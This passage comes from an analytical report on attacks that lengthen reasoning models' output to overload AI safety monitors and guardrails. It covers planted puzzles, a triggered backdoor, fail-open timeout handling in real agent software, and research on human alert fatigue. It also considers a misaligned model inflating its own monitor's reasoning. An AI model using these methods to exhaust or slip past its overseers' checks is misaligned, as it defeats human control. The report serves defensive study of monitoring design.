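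Outside text can change the length of a model's reasoning because the model receives its instructions, the user's question and any fetched web page or file as one sequence. A demanding passage in a fetched page can therefore trigger reasoning that the user never asked for. The user may not find out, because providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users these reasoning tokens (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, *OVERTHINK*, 2025).

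The length of a model's reasoning also does not match how difficult people would judge the task to be. Kumar and colleagues found that three models used about 21,000 tokens on an average sudoku but only about 8,900 on an average problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can verify. Even trivial questions can trigger long reasoning; *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of 2 + 3.

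### Four attacks

Four studies lengthened models' reasoning in different ways. Kumar and colleagues planted an unrelated, laborious problem in text that a model retrieves while answering a user's question. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that other models reason about at great length. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, used a genetic algorithm to rearrange ordinary maths problems until they no longer made logical sense. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, altered the model itself so that a secret trigger would keep it from ever reaching a conclusion.

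| Study | What the attacker needs | Models tested | Increase in tokens | Did the answer stay correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | A way to plant text the model will read | Nine, including o1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 | 1.4 to 46 times | Mostly |
| Liu and colleagues | An ordinary user's access, plus an open model to prepare on | Ten, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 | 6.5 to 7 times on average | The main results do not cover this |
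| Wang and colleagues | An ordinary user's access and about 60 queries per model | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 to 25 times on average | The altered problems may have no correct answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Control of the model before the victim installs it | Four small open models | 2.5 to 7.6 times, up to a cap of 4,000 tokens | No answer when triggered |

These multiples depend heavily on each study's baseline. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, o1 normally used between 160 and 1,300 reasoning tokens, depending on the task. Under attack, it used between 7,150 and 7,710 on every task. The planted problem added roughly 7,000 tokens whatever the user had asked, and the 46-fold increase came from the task that normally needed the least reasoning. If a monitor were equally susceptible, the same 7,000 tokens would multiply its reasoning by about 70 if it normally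 wrote 100 tokens, and by 2.4 if it normally wrote 5,000.

ReasoningBomb's figure of 6.5 to 7 times compares its attack with the average of two sets of ordinary questions. Models used about 1,200 reasoning tokens on the easier set and 4,300 on the harder one. The most effective version of the attack made them use about 19,300, nearly 16 times as many as the easier set and 4.5 times as many as the harder one.

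Wang and colleagues' headline figure, a 26-fold increase in response length, compares DeepSeek-R1's single longest response to altered competition problems with its longest response to the originals. It also comes from the most favourable of twelve combinations of model and problem set. In half of the twelve, the average length rose less than fivefold.

The Deadlock multiples reflect the token cap the researchers set, since every triggered run reached it. When they raised the cap to 20,000 tokens and retested two of the models, at least 93% of triggered runs still reached the new cap.

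The extra work is harder to notice when the answer is correct. Across the 45 pairs of model and task that Kumar and colleagues tested, accuracy fell in 30, rose in nine and stayed level in six, with an average loss of about two percentage points. The largest drop was 14 points, for Claude 3.7 on a set of murder mysteries. The attack therefore makes answers somewhat less accurate, but not enough for one user to spot. In a separate test on coding agents, all the finished programs passed their unit tests. Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of about 4 in Codex, 1.1 to 2.8 in Claude Code and 10 to 13 in OpenCode. Counting only reasoning tokens understates the increase for Claude Code, whose total output roughly quadrupled in the worst case because the agents wrote extra files to work on the planted problem.

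A model altered by the Deadlock method looks normal until someone uses the trigger. On six sets of 500 questions, the altered models scored within about three percentage points of the originals. Zhang and colleagues had to alter the model because they tried to get the same effect with ordinary text and failed, so an outsider who can only write text cannot use the attack.

Attackers don't always need to experiment on their target. Text that Kumar and colleagues prepared on one model increased reasoning in other models by 2.9 to 12 times. Wang and colleagues prepared their altered problems on a small open model, and the problems lengthened four larger models' responses to simple arithmetic questions by 2.3 to 8.1 times. Outsiders who can't measure how long a monitor takes to respond would depend on attacks transferring between models in this way.

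Newer models are not more resistant. Under the same attack, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,200 for o3-mini, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900, compared with 1,700 for Claude 3.7.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a monitor's budget is just enough to check every action once. An attacker then makes a share p of the checks cost k times as much. If the monitor still finishes each check it starts, the share of actions it can check is

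coverage = 1 / (1 + p × (k − 1))

If every check uses seven times as many tokens, coverage falls to 1/7, or 14%. If only 5% of checks are inflated this much, mean token use rises to 1 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.3 times the original and coverage falls to 77%. The table also includes a weak attack and one that matches the largest increase in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

| Share of checks inflated | Cost × 1.2 | Cost × 7 | Cost × 46 |
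|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 94% | 69% |
| 5% | 99% | 77% | 31% |
| 20% | 96% | 45% | 10% |
| 100% | 83% | 14% | 2% |

If the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it checks and skips checks at random, it catches 69% of all harmful actions at 77% coverage and 13% at 14% coverage.

A sevenfold rise in reasoning raises the total cost of a check by less than sevenfold when the monitor also reads a lot. For the monitor in the earlier example, which reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500, the cost of a check would rise 2.2 times. Coverage would then fall to 45% if the attacker inflated every check, and to 94% if the attacker inflated 5% of them. The 14% figure applies to a monitor that spends nearly all its budget on writing, such as one that judges short commands. It also roughly applies to any monitor limited mainly by time.

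Spare capacity also affects the result. A monitor with 30% more budget than it needs would completely absorb the 5% case. Gu and colleagues note more generally that the size of an increase in a model's resource use does not alone determine whether the surrounding system will fail. That also depends on how much spare capacity the system has, whether a limit cuts the increase short, and which other users share the same machines.

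Liu and colleagues simulated a shared server that handled one request at a time in order of arrival. The ordinary requests were short factual questions. With responses capped at 32,000 tokens, hostile requests made up 5% of the traffic and took 48% of the computing time. At 10% of the traffic, they took 64%, and the server completed about half as many ordinary requests per minute. Those shares imply that a hostile request took 16 to 18 times as long as an ordinary one, well above the sevenfold average, because the ordinary questions were so easy. The simulation used only ten hostile prompts, so the figures are rough. A monitor that mostly gives quick verdicts on routine actions would be similarly vulnerable if an attacker could lengthen its reasoning as much.

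The effort needed to inflate 5% of checks depends heavily on the attacker. A user would have to submit 5% of the traffic, but the requests can be tiny. Prompts from the shortest version of ReasoningBomb averaged 60 tokens and drew about 17,000 in response, and on a flat-rate subscription the user pays nothing extra for them. An outsider who plants text in a popular page or code library may need to do so only once, since the text triggers extra reasoning whenever a model reads it.

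### Honest questions that take as long

Operators could treat unusually long reasoning as a sign of attack. This works when the task is easy. If a model uses 7,000 tokens on a question that normally takes 160, its input almost certainly contains something odd.

An alarm based on token count works badly when legitimate tasks are hard. Liu and colleagues also gave their models problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians. The models used about 12,300 reasoning tokens on each problem, and the attack used only 1.56 times as many. On DeepSeek-R1, the attack's total output was just 19% longer than the output for AIME problems. In the 20,000-token test in Zhang and colleagues' Deadlock study, unmodified models reached the cap on four or five of the 30 AIME problems. An alarm set at that length would have caught nearly every triggered run, but it would also have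 flagged about one in seven of these legitimate problems.

Honest mistakes in a prompt can also cause long reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared their method with problems that were missing a necessary fact. Those problems alone raised the average length of DeepSeek-R1's responses to competition questions from 355 tokens to 4,323. On the two easier sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote less when a fact was missing. An operator would need to know how a particular model responds to flawed input before inferring anything from the length of its responses.

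Content-based detectors have not done much better against natural-looking text. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural wording with a language model that judged both the request and the first 2,000 tokens of the response. Together they flagged 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's requests, compared with 1.1% of legitimate AIME problems. The same combination caught every request from two older methods, one that produces gibberish and one that produces very long prompts.

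Signals from inside the model may help detect reasoning-token inflation. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) sorts a model's output into direct answers, useful reflection, excessive reflection and endless repetition. Its classifier uses the output's length so far and two measures of attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each part of the earlier text as it writes. Across five models, the classifier assigned the right category about 90% of the time, and the abnormal patterns often appeared before the repetition began. The method needs access to the model's internals, which an organisation that rents its monitor through a commercial service normally doesn't have.

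Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not identify attackers, because the four categories describe the reasoning, not its cause. An honest question can send a model into a loop, and an attacker can submit a real puzzle that the model works through sensibly. Length therefore can't separate hostile inflation from ordinary overthinking unless the operator knows how long the task should take. A monitor's normal range should be easier to learn than a chatbot's, because a monitor repeats the same narrow task. But a monitor has good reason to think longest about doubtful cases, and an operator who stops those early loses the most important checks.

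### From answering questions to monitoring

All four attack studies measured models that were answering questions, solving problems or writing code, rather than monitors, and their results carry over to monitors less well than one might expect. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried six earlier methods, including OverThink and ReasoningBomb, on a guardrail built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The methods increased its reasoning by only 11% to 20% compared with harmless text of the same length. They explain that a guardrail's instructions confine it to judging whether an action is safe, so it inspects an unrelated puzzle rather than trying to solve it.

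Placement also seems to matter. ReasoningBomb's puzzles are meant to come from the user as a request, but when Kumar and colleagues planted them in retrieved text, o1's reasoning grew by no more than a fifth. In both comparisons, researchers were testing rival methods against their own. Zhou and colleagues' comparison also covers only one, fairly old model, so newer guardrails may be more susceptible.

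Zhou and colleagues' own attack, however, made guardrails write 13 to 63 times as much. It worked on all eight models they tried because it prolonged the safety analysis itself. An attacker thus needs a method suited to monitoring, and at least one exists. The second premise, that the party being checked can increase the monitor's workload, holds for monitors that reason in writing, but the evidence for it comes from this one study. The four other studies show that long reasoning is a general weakness of reasoning models, but the increases they measured should not be used as estimates for a monitor.

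How easily someone can exploit the weakness depends on what the monitor reads. A user has the most direct route, since most monitors have to read the user's request to judge whether an action fits it. An outsider's planted text reaches the monitor only if the monitor reads the pages and files the agent fetched. A supplier who has tampered with the monitor's underlying model only needs the trigger to appear somewhere in the input.

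None of these studies tests whether a misaligned model could inflate its own monitor's reasoning. The model would have an obvious opportunity to do so if the monitor reads everything it writes. Claude Code's monitor does not see the agent's prose, so the agent has little besides its commands with which to lengthen the monitor's reasoning.

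## What happens when a check does not finish in time

Slowing a monitor does not help an attacker until the system has to decide, without a verdict, whether to let an action proceed. The outcome then depends on a rule the system's designers chose or a default nobody considered. The third premise, that overseers skip or weaken checks under overload while the actions go ahead, is therefore true of only some automated checks.

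### Four outcomes

When a check runs out of time, the system can hold the action, let it through unchecked, stop the check early or switch to one that uses fewer resources.

| Outcome | Cost if the action is harmful | Cost if the action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The system holds or refuses the action | None | Delay, or work that never gets done |
| The action passes unchecked | The full harm | None |
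| The check stops early | Depends on whether the monitor has reached a verdict | Depends on the same thing |
| A cheaper check decides | The harm, if the cheaper check misses it | Often more false alarms |

Holding one action can block many later ones. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that refuses any tool call whose effect it cannot determine. In simulated medical tasks, the guardrail stopped the agent from registering the patient in every harmless case, and most of the agent's later calls failed because the patient did not exist in the system. A timeout at the same step would have had the same effect, although overload did not cause these refusals.

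Stopping a check early may leave the system without a verdict. Gu and colleagues give the example of Ultralytics, a software package for object detection, which abandons the remaining images in a batch once a time limit passes, leaving full results for the finished images and none for the rest. Similarly, a monitor that reasons before giving a verdict usually has none if it is stopped halfway. The system still has to choose between failing open and failing closed.

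A check that needs less computation can save a lot of time. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guardrails for robots on harmless tasks. One that reasoned about every low-level movement added 22.81 seconds per task. Guardrails that made a single call to a specially trained model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and one that only matched rules added almost no time.

How much quality is lost depends on the two checks. In the image-recognition system described earlier, where a small model passes difficult images to a larger one, a limit on total escalations protected the larger model from a flood. For users without an account, the limit also raised the share of legitimate escalations refused from 2.8% to 52.1%. The small model handled those images instead, and Gu and colleagues report that estimated accuracy on legitimate images fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. An average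 like this should not reassure an overseer much, because an attacker needs the fallback check to miss only one particular action.

A check that uses less compute can also be stricter. If Claude Code kept the quick check's answer whenever the written reasoning did not finish in time, the monitor would block more harmless actions but would probably miss fewer dangerous ones.

### How much slower a check has to become

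Gu and colleagues give a simple formula for the delay. Suppose a system works through several stages in order and normally takes time T. One stage takes up a share f of that time, and an attack makes this stage A times slower. If nothing else changes, the new total is

T × (1 + f × (A − 1))

The system misses a deadline D only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

If a stage normally takes a tenth of the total time (f = 0.1) and the deadline is twice the normal total (D/T = 2), the threshold is a slowdown factor of 1 + 1/0.1 = 11. An attack that makes the stage ten times slower would not cause the check to miss its deadline.

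| Stage's share of normal time | Deadline 1.2 × normal | Deadline 2 × normal | Deadline 5 × normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 11 | 41 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 3 | 9 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 2 | 5 |

The bottom row applies when the timeout covers the check alone. A guardrail may take only a tenth of an agent's working time, but if the software stops waiting for it after twice its usual duration, an attacker only has to make it take slightly longer than that. A longer timeout makes a harmful action less likely to go ahead unchecked, but every agent may then have to wait longer.

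### Six conditions for a system failure

Gu and colleagues identify six conditions that determine whether a slower component causes a failure, drawing mostly on studies of cameras and self-driving cars.

1. The slowed stage has to make up enough of the total time. One attack slowed the tracking of objects between video frames by a factor of 454 on average, but the whole camera system by only 28. By the formula, tracking normally took about 6% of the time.
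2. The possible slowdown has to exceed the spare time. Most systems have a ceiling on the amount of work, such as the number of boxes an object detector can propose. One analysis concluded that on a graphics chip, removing duplicate boxes could not break a deadline of 100 to 500 milliseconds even at that ceiling. On an ordinary processor, one detector's ceiling allowed a delay of two seconds, while a later version stayed under half a second.
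3. Existing limits change the kind of failure. A system that reaches a cap or timeout stops getting slower and starts to cut answers short, drop items or refuse requests.
4. Work may accumulate. False objects from one video frame can stay in the tracker's memory and add work to the next. In one test, the average number of tracked objects grew from about 20 to 1,678. The size of the backlog and the time needed to clear it after the attack then matter more than the delay to any single item.
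5. Other users may share the resource. The attack that sent nearly all images to the larger model only about doubled that model's work. But the model was already near capacity, and the delay that 99% of ordinary users' requests stayed within grew by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how requests arrived.
6. The system's response to a late result decides the harm. In a driving simulation, the attack on tracking led to crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car programmed to stop safely when its camera data came late would have lost time instead.

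Gu and colleagues also report that attackers can make guardrails overspend, but the delay becomes a missed check only where the system fails open.

### A choice between speed and data

The clearest measurement of the third condition comes from traffic monitoring. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a detector finds people and vehicles in an image and sends each vehicle to a number-plate reader. It used trained models and the kinds of queues that companies use, but nobody had deployed it. Slightly altered images made the detector report a huge number of nonexistent vehicles, and the plate reader had to process each one.

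Li and colleagues then tried three ordinary defences. They raised the minimum confidence score at which the detector reported an object, processed plates in batches, and capped the length of the queues between stages, dropping any item that arrived at a full queue.

| Condition | Images per second | Vehicles sent to the plate reader and processed | Detections dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
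| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, stricter detector | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, stricter detector and batches | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, batches and limited queues | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| Attack, all three defences | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

The system took about a minute or more per image without limited queues. Limiting the queues restored 50% to 69% of its normal speed, but only by discarding 96.1% to 96.7% of the detections. The same queues dropped nothing on normal images. An operator who watched only the speed would have seen the recovery but not the lost detections.

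Every image in the run that produced the 96.7% figure was an attack image, so most of the discarded vehicles were false. Li and colleagues argue that the system would lose real vehicles at the same rate, because a full queue discards vehicles whether or not they are real. This is plausible, but they did not test limited queues on a mixture of normal and attack images. When they tested a mixture without the queue limits, one attack image in a hundred roughly halved the speed, from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second.

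An oversight system could face the same choice if its monitor checked actions from a queue. If the system dropped actions from the queue and let them run unchecked, it would be failing open, and the monitor would appear to keep up. If it held each action until the check finished, the agents would slow down and their users would soon complain.

### Systems that fail open

As of April 2026, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service completed requests without filtering if its content filter was down or too slow. The filter, described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, screens requests and answers for harmful material. An unfiltered reply carried the usual success code, along with an error message in a field that Microsoft advised developers to check. An application that ignored the field would have treated the unfiltered answer like any other. Microsoft also monitors the service for misuse,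 so it might detect some of the missed material later.

Failing open is common in smaller projects too. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. It found 146 cases across 30 of the systems where the code should have rejected an invalid reply but used a default or carried on as if the reply were normal. It labels all of them "fail-open handling", although some of the defaults are safe. In one system, for example, the agent does not use a tool unless the reply contains a "yes".

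A serious example is an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The code allows the action if the request to the model fails or the reply is empty or unreadable. A reasoning monitor that ran out of tokens before giving its verdict could well return such a reply. Two later guards would block the action if they received an error, but the first check has already turned the failure into an ordinary "allow".

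Weng and colleagues judged that an attacker could technically exploit 23 of the 146 gaps. Rejecting the invalid reply would have limited the attack in one of those 23 cases and fully stopped it in none. Other weaknesses contributed more to these attacks. The study is good evidence that automated checks often fail open, but it does not show attackers using overload to get harmful actions through them.

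### Attacks on systems that fail closed

Failing closed blocks unchecked actions, but it also lets anyone who can stop the checks stop legitimate work. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) shows how severe such blocking can be, using an attack that makes the guardrail return the wrong verdict rather than slowing it down. The attacker adds a short, harmless-looking text to a user's requests. On Llama Guard 3, Meta's guardrail model, adding about 30 characters blocked more than 97% of requests, including ordinary questions and programming tasks.

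This attack requires considerable access. The attacker has to change the template that the victim's software adds to each request, for instance by exploiting a security flaw or tricking the user into installing a bad template. The 97% result also relied on knowing the guardrail's internal weights, which Meta publishes. In another test, the attackers altered a model's training data instead, and 20 examples made a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of requests. Someone with that much access could often do worse, though a stream of refusals may attract less suspicion than a crash.

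Overloading a guardrail that fails closed would have a similar effect without a wrong verdict. It could also affect more people, since a shared guardrail delays everyone who relies on it, while a changed template affects only its users. Robots have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues describe an attack in which a few spoken words that sounded like a safety warning made robots halt in up to 98.3% of trials.

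Repeated blocking may also push an operator towards failing open. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, changed its rules after an accident on 18 November 2025. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, a data file for its bot detector grew beyond a fixed size limit. Newer servers returned errors instead of web pages. Older servers let the traffic through with a bot score of zero, which caused some customers' rules to treat real visitors as bots. As in Gemini CLI, later software treated a default value as a verdict, but this time that blocked people. A separate value meaning "not checked" would have avoided both errors.

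Cloudflare now prefers to "fail stale", which means using the last configuration that worked. If none is available, the bot detector fails open, because the company considers unfiltered traffic better than an outage. Cloudflare also expects to let customers choose between failing open and closed for some services. Failing stale would suit a monitor's settings but not its verdicts, since an earlier approval is weak evidence that a new action is safe. An attacker who could not get past a guardrail might still cause enough disruption that its operator relaxes it.

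### A file edit, a payment and a medical alert

The better rule depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful given that its check did not finish, H the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and W the loss if a harmless one has to wait. Failing closed costs less on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × W

When the user can restore an edited file, H is usually a few minutes' work. The system can let the edit through, mark it as unchecked and run the check later. This works only while the edit remains reversible. A change to a program that starts automatically a minute later may do permanent damage before anyone restores the file.

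A payment should normally wait until its check finishes. Suppose a fraudulent payment loses $10,000 and holding an honest one costs $1. If only one payment in 100,000 were fraudulent, letting an unchecked payment through would lose 10 cents on average, which is less than holding it would cost. But an attacker can choose to overload the check just as the fraudulent payment arrives. If one in 100 unchecked payments were fraudulent, the average loss would be $100. The usual rate of fraud is therefore the wrong value for p when someone can make the check fail.

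Holding a payment also requires a plan for releasing it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a timeout that passes an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by their impact and how easy they are to reverse. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run while the system notifies the operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval. The file edit belongs in the lowest tier and a large payment in the highest.

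A medical alert fits this scheme less well because failing to act is the greater danger. Suppose an AI system that monitors patients' readings tries to call a nurse, but the check on the alert does not finish in time. A needless visit takes a few minutes, while a missed emergency can kill the patient. Even if nine in ten unchecked alerts were false, sending them all would mean nine wasted visits for every patient who needed help. The system should therefore send the alert and mark it as unchecked.

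The same system should not change a patient's medication without a completed check. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, makes a similar distinction. Its guardrail refuses ordinary actions when a check fails, but operators can approve a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or asking a person for help. Each has its own narrow conditions. A hospital would need such conditions for alerts too, since an attacker who knew that unchecked alerts always went through could flood the nurses with false ones.

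## Alert fatigue in hospitals and security teams

When an automated check runs out of time, the system follows a preset rule or default, which people who fall behind usually lack. They may leave some items unread, glance at others, or dismiss a whole category out of habit. Hospitals and computer-security teams have long had more alerts than people can handle, so research on them is the best evidence on whether overloaded reviewers let harmful items through.

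In intensive care, bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's readings leave a set range. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day, and earlier findings that more than 80% of alarms need no action. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, nurses sometimes ignore alarms or wrongly turn them off, and two US safety bodies have blamed deaths on alarm fatigue. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a report of 566 alarm-related deaths from one of them, the Food and Drug Administration, but that total does not show how many resulted from fatigue.

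### Overload, desensitisation and distrust

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two explanations for why people stop responding to alerts. Overload means a person receives more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort, so they miss relevant alerts among irrelevant ones. Desensitisation means people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

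People may also ignore alarms because they distrust them. They learn how often an alarm is right and respond about that often, which psychologists call probability matching. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) cites experiments in which people knew that an alarm system was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and complied with it at roughly those rates. People who can check an alarm for themselves spend time doing so, while those who can't tend to obey every alarm or ignore every one.

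| Explanation | Responses should fall when | Responses should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | More alerts arrive at once, or the work gets more complex | The load falls |
| Desensitisation | People have seen the same alert for a long time | Someone retires or redesigns the alert |
| Distrust | A larger share of alarms is false | People see enough true alarms to believe them again |

The explanations also differ in how long the effect should last. Overload should end soon after the extra alerts stop, but distrust could last much longer because people who no longer believe an alarm need new evidence before they take it seriously again.

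### Clinicians and 1.27 million reminders

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitisation using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the record system showed these clinicians 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. The reminders are the better test because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings, which left that rate little room to fall.

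Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate.

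Much of the 30% drop could be arithmetic. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If that clinician got one more, ignored it, and acted on the others as before, the acceptance rate would fall by 24%, because the same number of accepted reminders would be divided by 4.2 instead of 3.2. A falling rate therefore does not show that clinicians paid less attention to important reminders. Ancker and colleagues also did not check which dismissals were mistakes, and they compared different clinicians rather than the same clinician on busy and quiet days.

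In an earlier study they cite, experts reviewed patients' charts to identify drug-interaction warnings that clinicians had been wrong to dismiss. The only factor linked to these errors was the number of non-critical alerts that had arrived at the same time. This is more direct evidence of overload than an acceptance rate, because it comes closer to measuring mistakes.

In the New York data, clinicians who saw more patients in a year accepted about the same share of reminders as those who saw fewer. But yearly totals are a crude measure of how rushed someone is, because a clinician who works two days a week has few visits a year and may still be very busy on both days. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so their result is weak evidence about how clinicians respond to reminders when they are rushed.

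They found no sign of desensitisation either, although this test was much smaller, covering six newly introduced reminders among 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

Other evidence points the other way. In a trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors received alerts asking them to recruit patients for medical research, and their response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described both overload and desensitisation. Some said they read alerts properly again after making an error or changing jobs, then went back to clicking through them.

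Both findings could be right. The New York clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year when the six new ones were added, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before the study could measure any decline. Interviews show what doctors notice about themselves, but not how often it happens. Some of the Australian doctors also said they could recognise an alert at a glance and deal with it correctly, so a quick dismissal is not always a sign of fatigue.

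For the same reason, a high dismissal rate is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, report that clinicians consistently override more than 90% of drug-interaction alerts, and describe alert fatigue as progressive desensitisation. Overload, distrust or mostly irrelevant warnings would each produce the same override rate.

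### An experiment with false alarms

Layman and Roden directly tested the effect of false alarms. They recruited 52 people at a US university, through computing courses, mailing lists and the university's security office, and analysed the results of 51. Participants played junior security analysts. Each alarm flagged a user who had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, a possible sign of a stolen password. Participants had a guide to help them decide whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it.

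Everyone judged 50 alarms. In one group half of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Share of true alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Share of true alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
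| Share of all decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |

The abstract gives the fall in precision, the share of escalated alarms that were true, as 47%. This is a fall of 47 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms. Most or all of it follows from the mix of alarms. Suppose a person escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones. With 25 of each, they escalate 20 true and 5 false alarms, a precision of 80%. With 7 true and 43 false, they escalate an average of 5.6 true and 8.6 false, a precision of 39%. Participants in the 86% group therefore may not have judged individual alarms any worse, which fits the almost identical share of correct decisions.

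The lost time is a more serious problem. The 86% group took 40% longer overall and averaged 21.4 seconds per alarm, compared with 15.6. At those speeds, an analyst would get through about 168 alarms an hour instead of 231. If the 86% group had had to stop after 13.4 minutes, a typical participant would have reached about 36 of the 50 alarms. False alarms can take up reviewers' time both by adding items to the queue and by making each item slower to judge. However, Layman and Roden did not compare times for true and false alarms, so the slowdown may only reflect false alarms taking longer to rule out.

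The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alarms they caught (p = 0.098). This is only weak evidence against the idea that overload makes people miss attacks they look at. The 86% group had only seven true alarms, so one miss lowered a participant's score by 14 percentage points, and the means differed by nine points in the direction that the alert-fatigue hypothesis predicts. Nobody had a deadline, everyone finished within an hour, and both groups saw the same number of alarms. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a higher share of false alarms, but not the effect of a very large number of alarms or of months of exposure.

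*Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that sudden surges in alerts cause worse failures than the usual background level does. Layman and Roden's experiment included nothing like a surge.

An earlier study of phishing emails, by Sawyer and Hancock, did find that people detected fewer attacks when attacks were rare. Layman and Roden point out that the effect appeared only when 99% of the messages were harmless. Overseers of AI may well face such conditions, since only about one alert in 1,100 was true in the worked example at the start. The thesis *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019) suggests that false alarms may instead help analysts notice attacks, by teaching them what normal activity looks like. That suggestion rests partly on personal experience, and none of the experiments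 discussed here tests it.

### Correct alarms about harmless events

Security analysts often call an alarm a "false positive" even when it was technically correct. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security centres, most of them in the UK. The 99% comes from one analyst's remark, not from a count. On further questioning, most of the alarms that analysts called false positives turned out to be what one participant called benign triggers. The rule had worked as intended, but the activity it detected had a legitimate explanation.

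One customer, for instance, sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. In another centre, analysts spent time on a burst of strange network traffic from a newly installed security tool, which the networking team sitting next to them had not mentioned.

A more accurate detector would still raise alarms like these, because the missing information is about the organisation. The same problem arises with AI agents. A monitor may correctly detect that an agent is deleting files, but whether the deletion is harmful depends on what the user asked for. A reviewer who cannot see the request has to find out what it was.

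The interviews also support distrust as an explanation. Analysts had little respect for alarms that came without an explanation. They had more respect for alarms from rules that they had written themselves and that combined several sources. Some analysts who worked for outside clients passed on doubtful alarms because they feared being fined or looking incompetent. One of Layman and Roden's participants also reported escalating extra alarms to avoid missing a threat. This caution helps prevent missed attacks, but it moves work to the next person in the chain.

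In 2013, thieves stole card data from the US retailer Target even though a newly bought tool had detected their malware and raised an alarm. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Staff had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest, but cannot establish, that the Minneapolis team may have distrusted the alarm.

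### Ranking alerts by risk

If reviewers cannot read everything, they can at least read the most suspicious alerts first. Risk-based alerting does this by scoring each alert partly on what else is happening around it. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ran the first systematic test. Their score rises when:

- the rule behind the alert has a high severity level
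- many alerts affect the same machine within a short time
- several different kinds of alert affect the same machine
- the alert is of a rare kind
- the alert does not recur on a regular schedule

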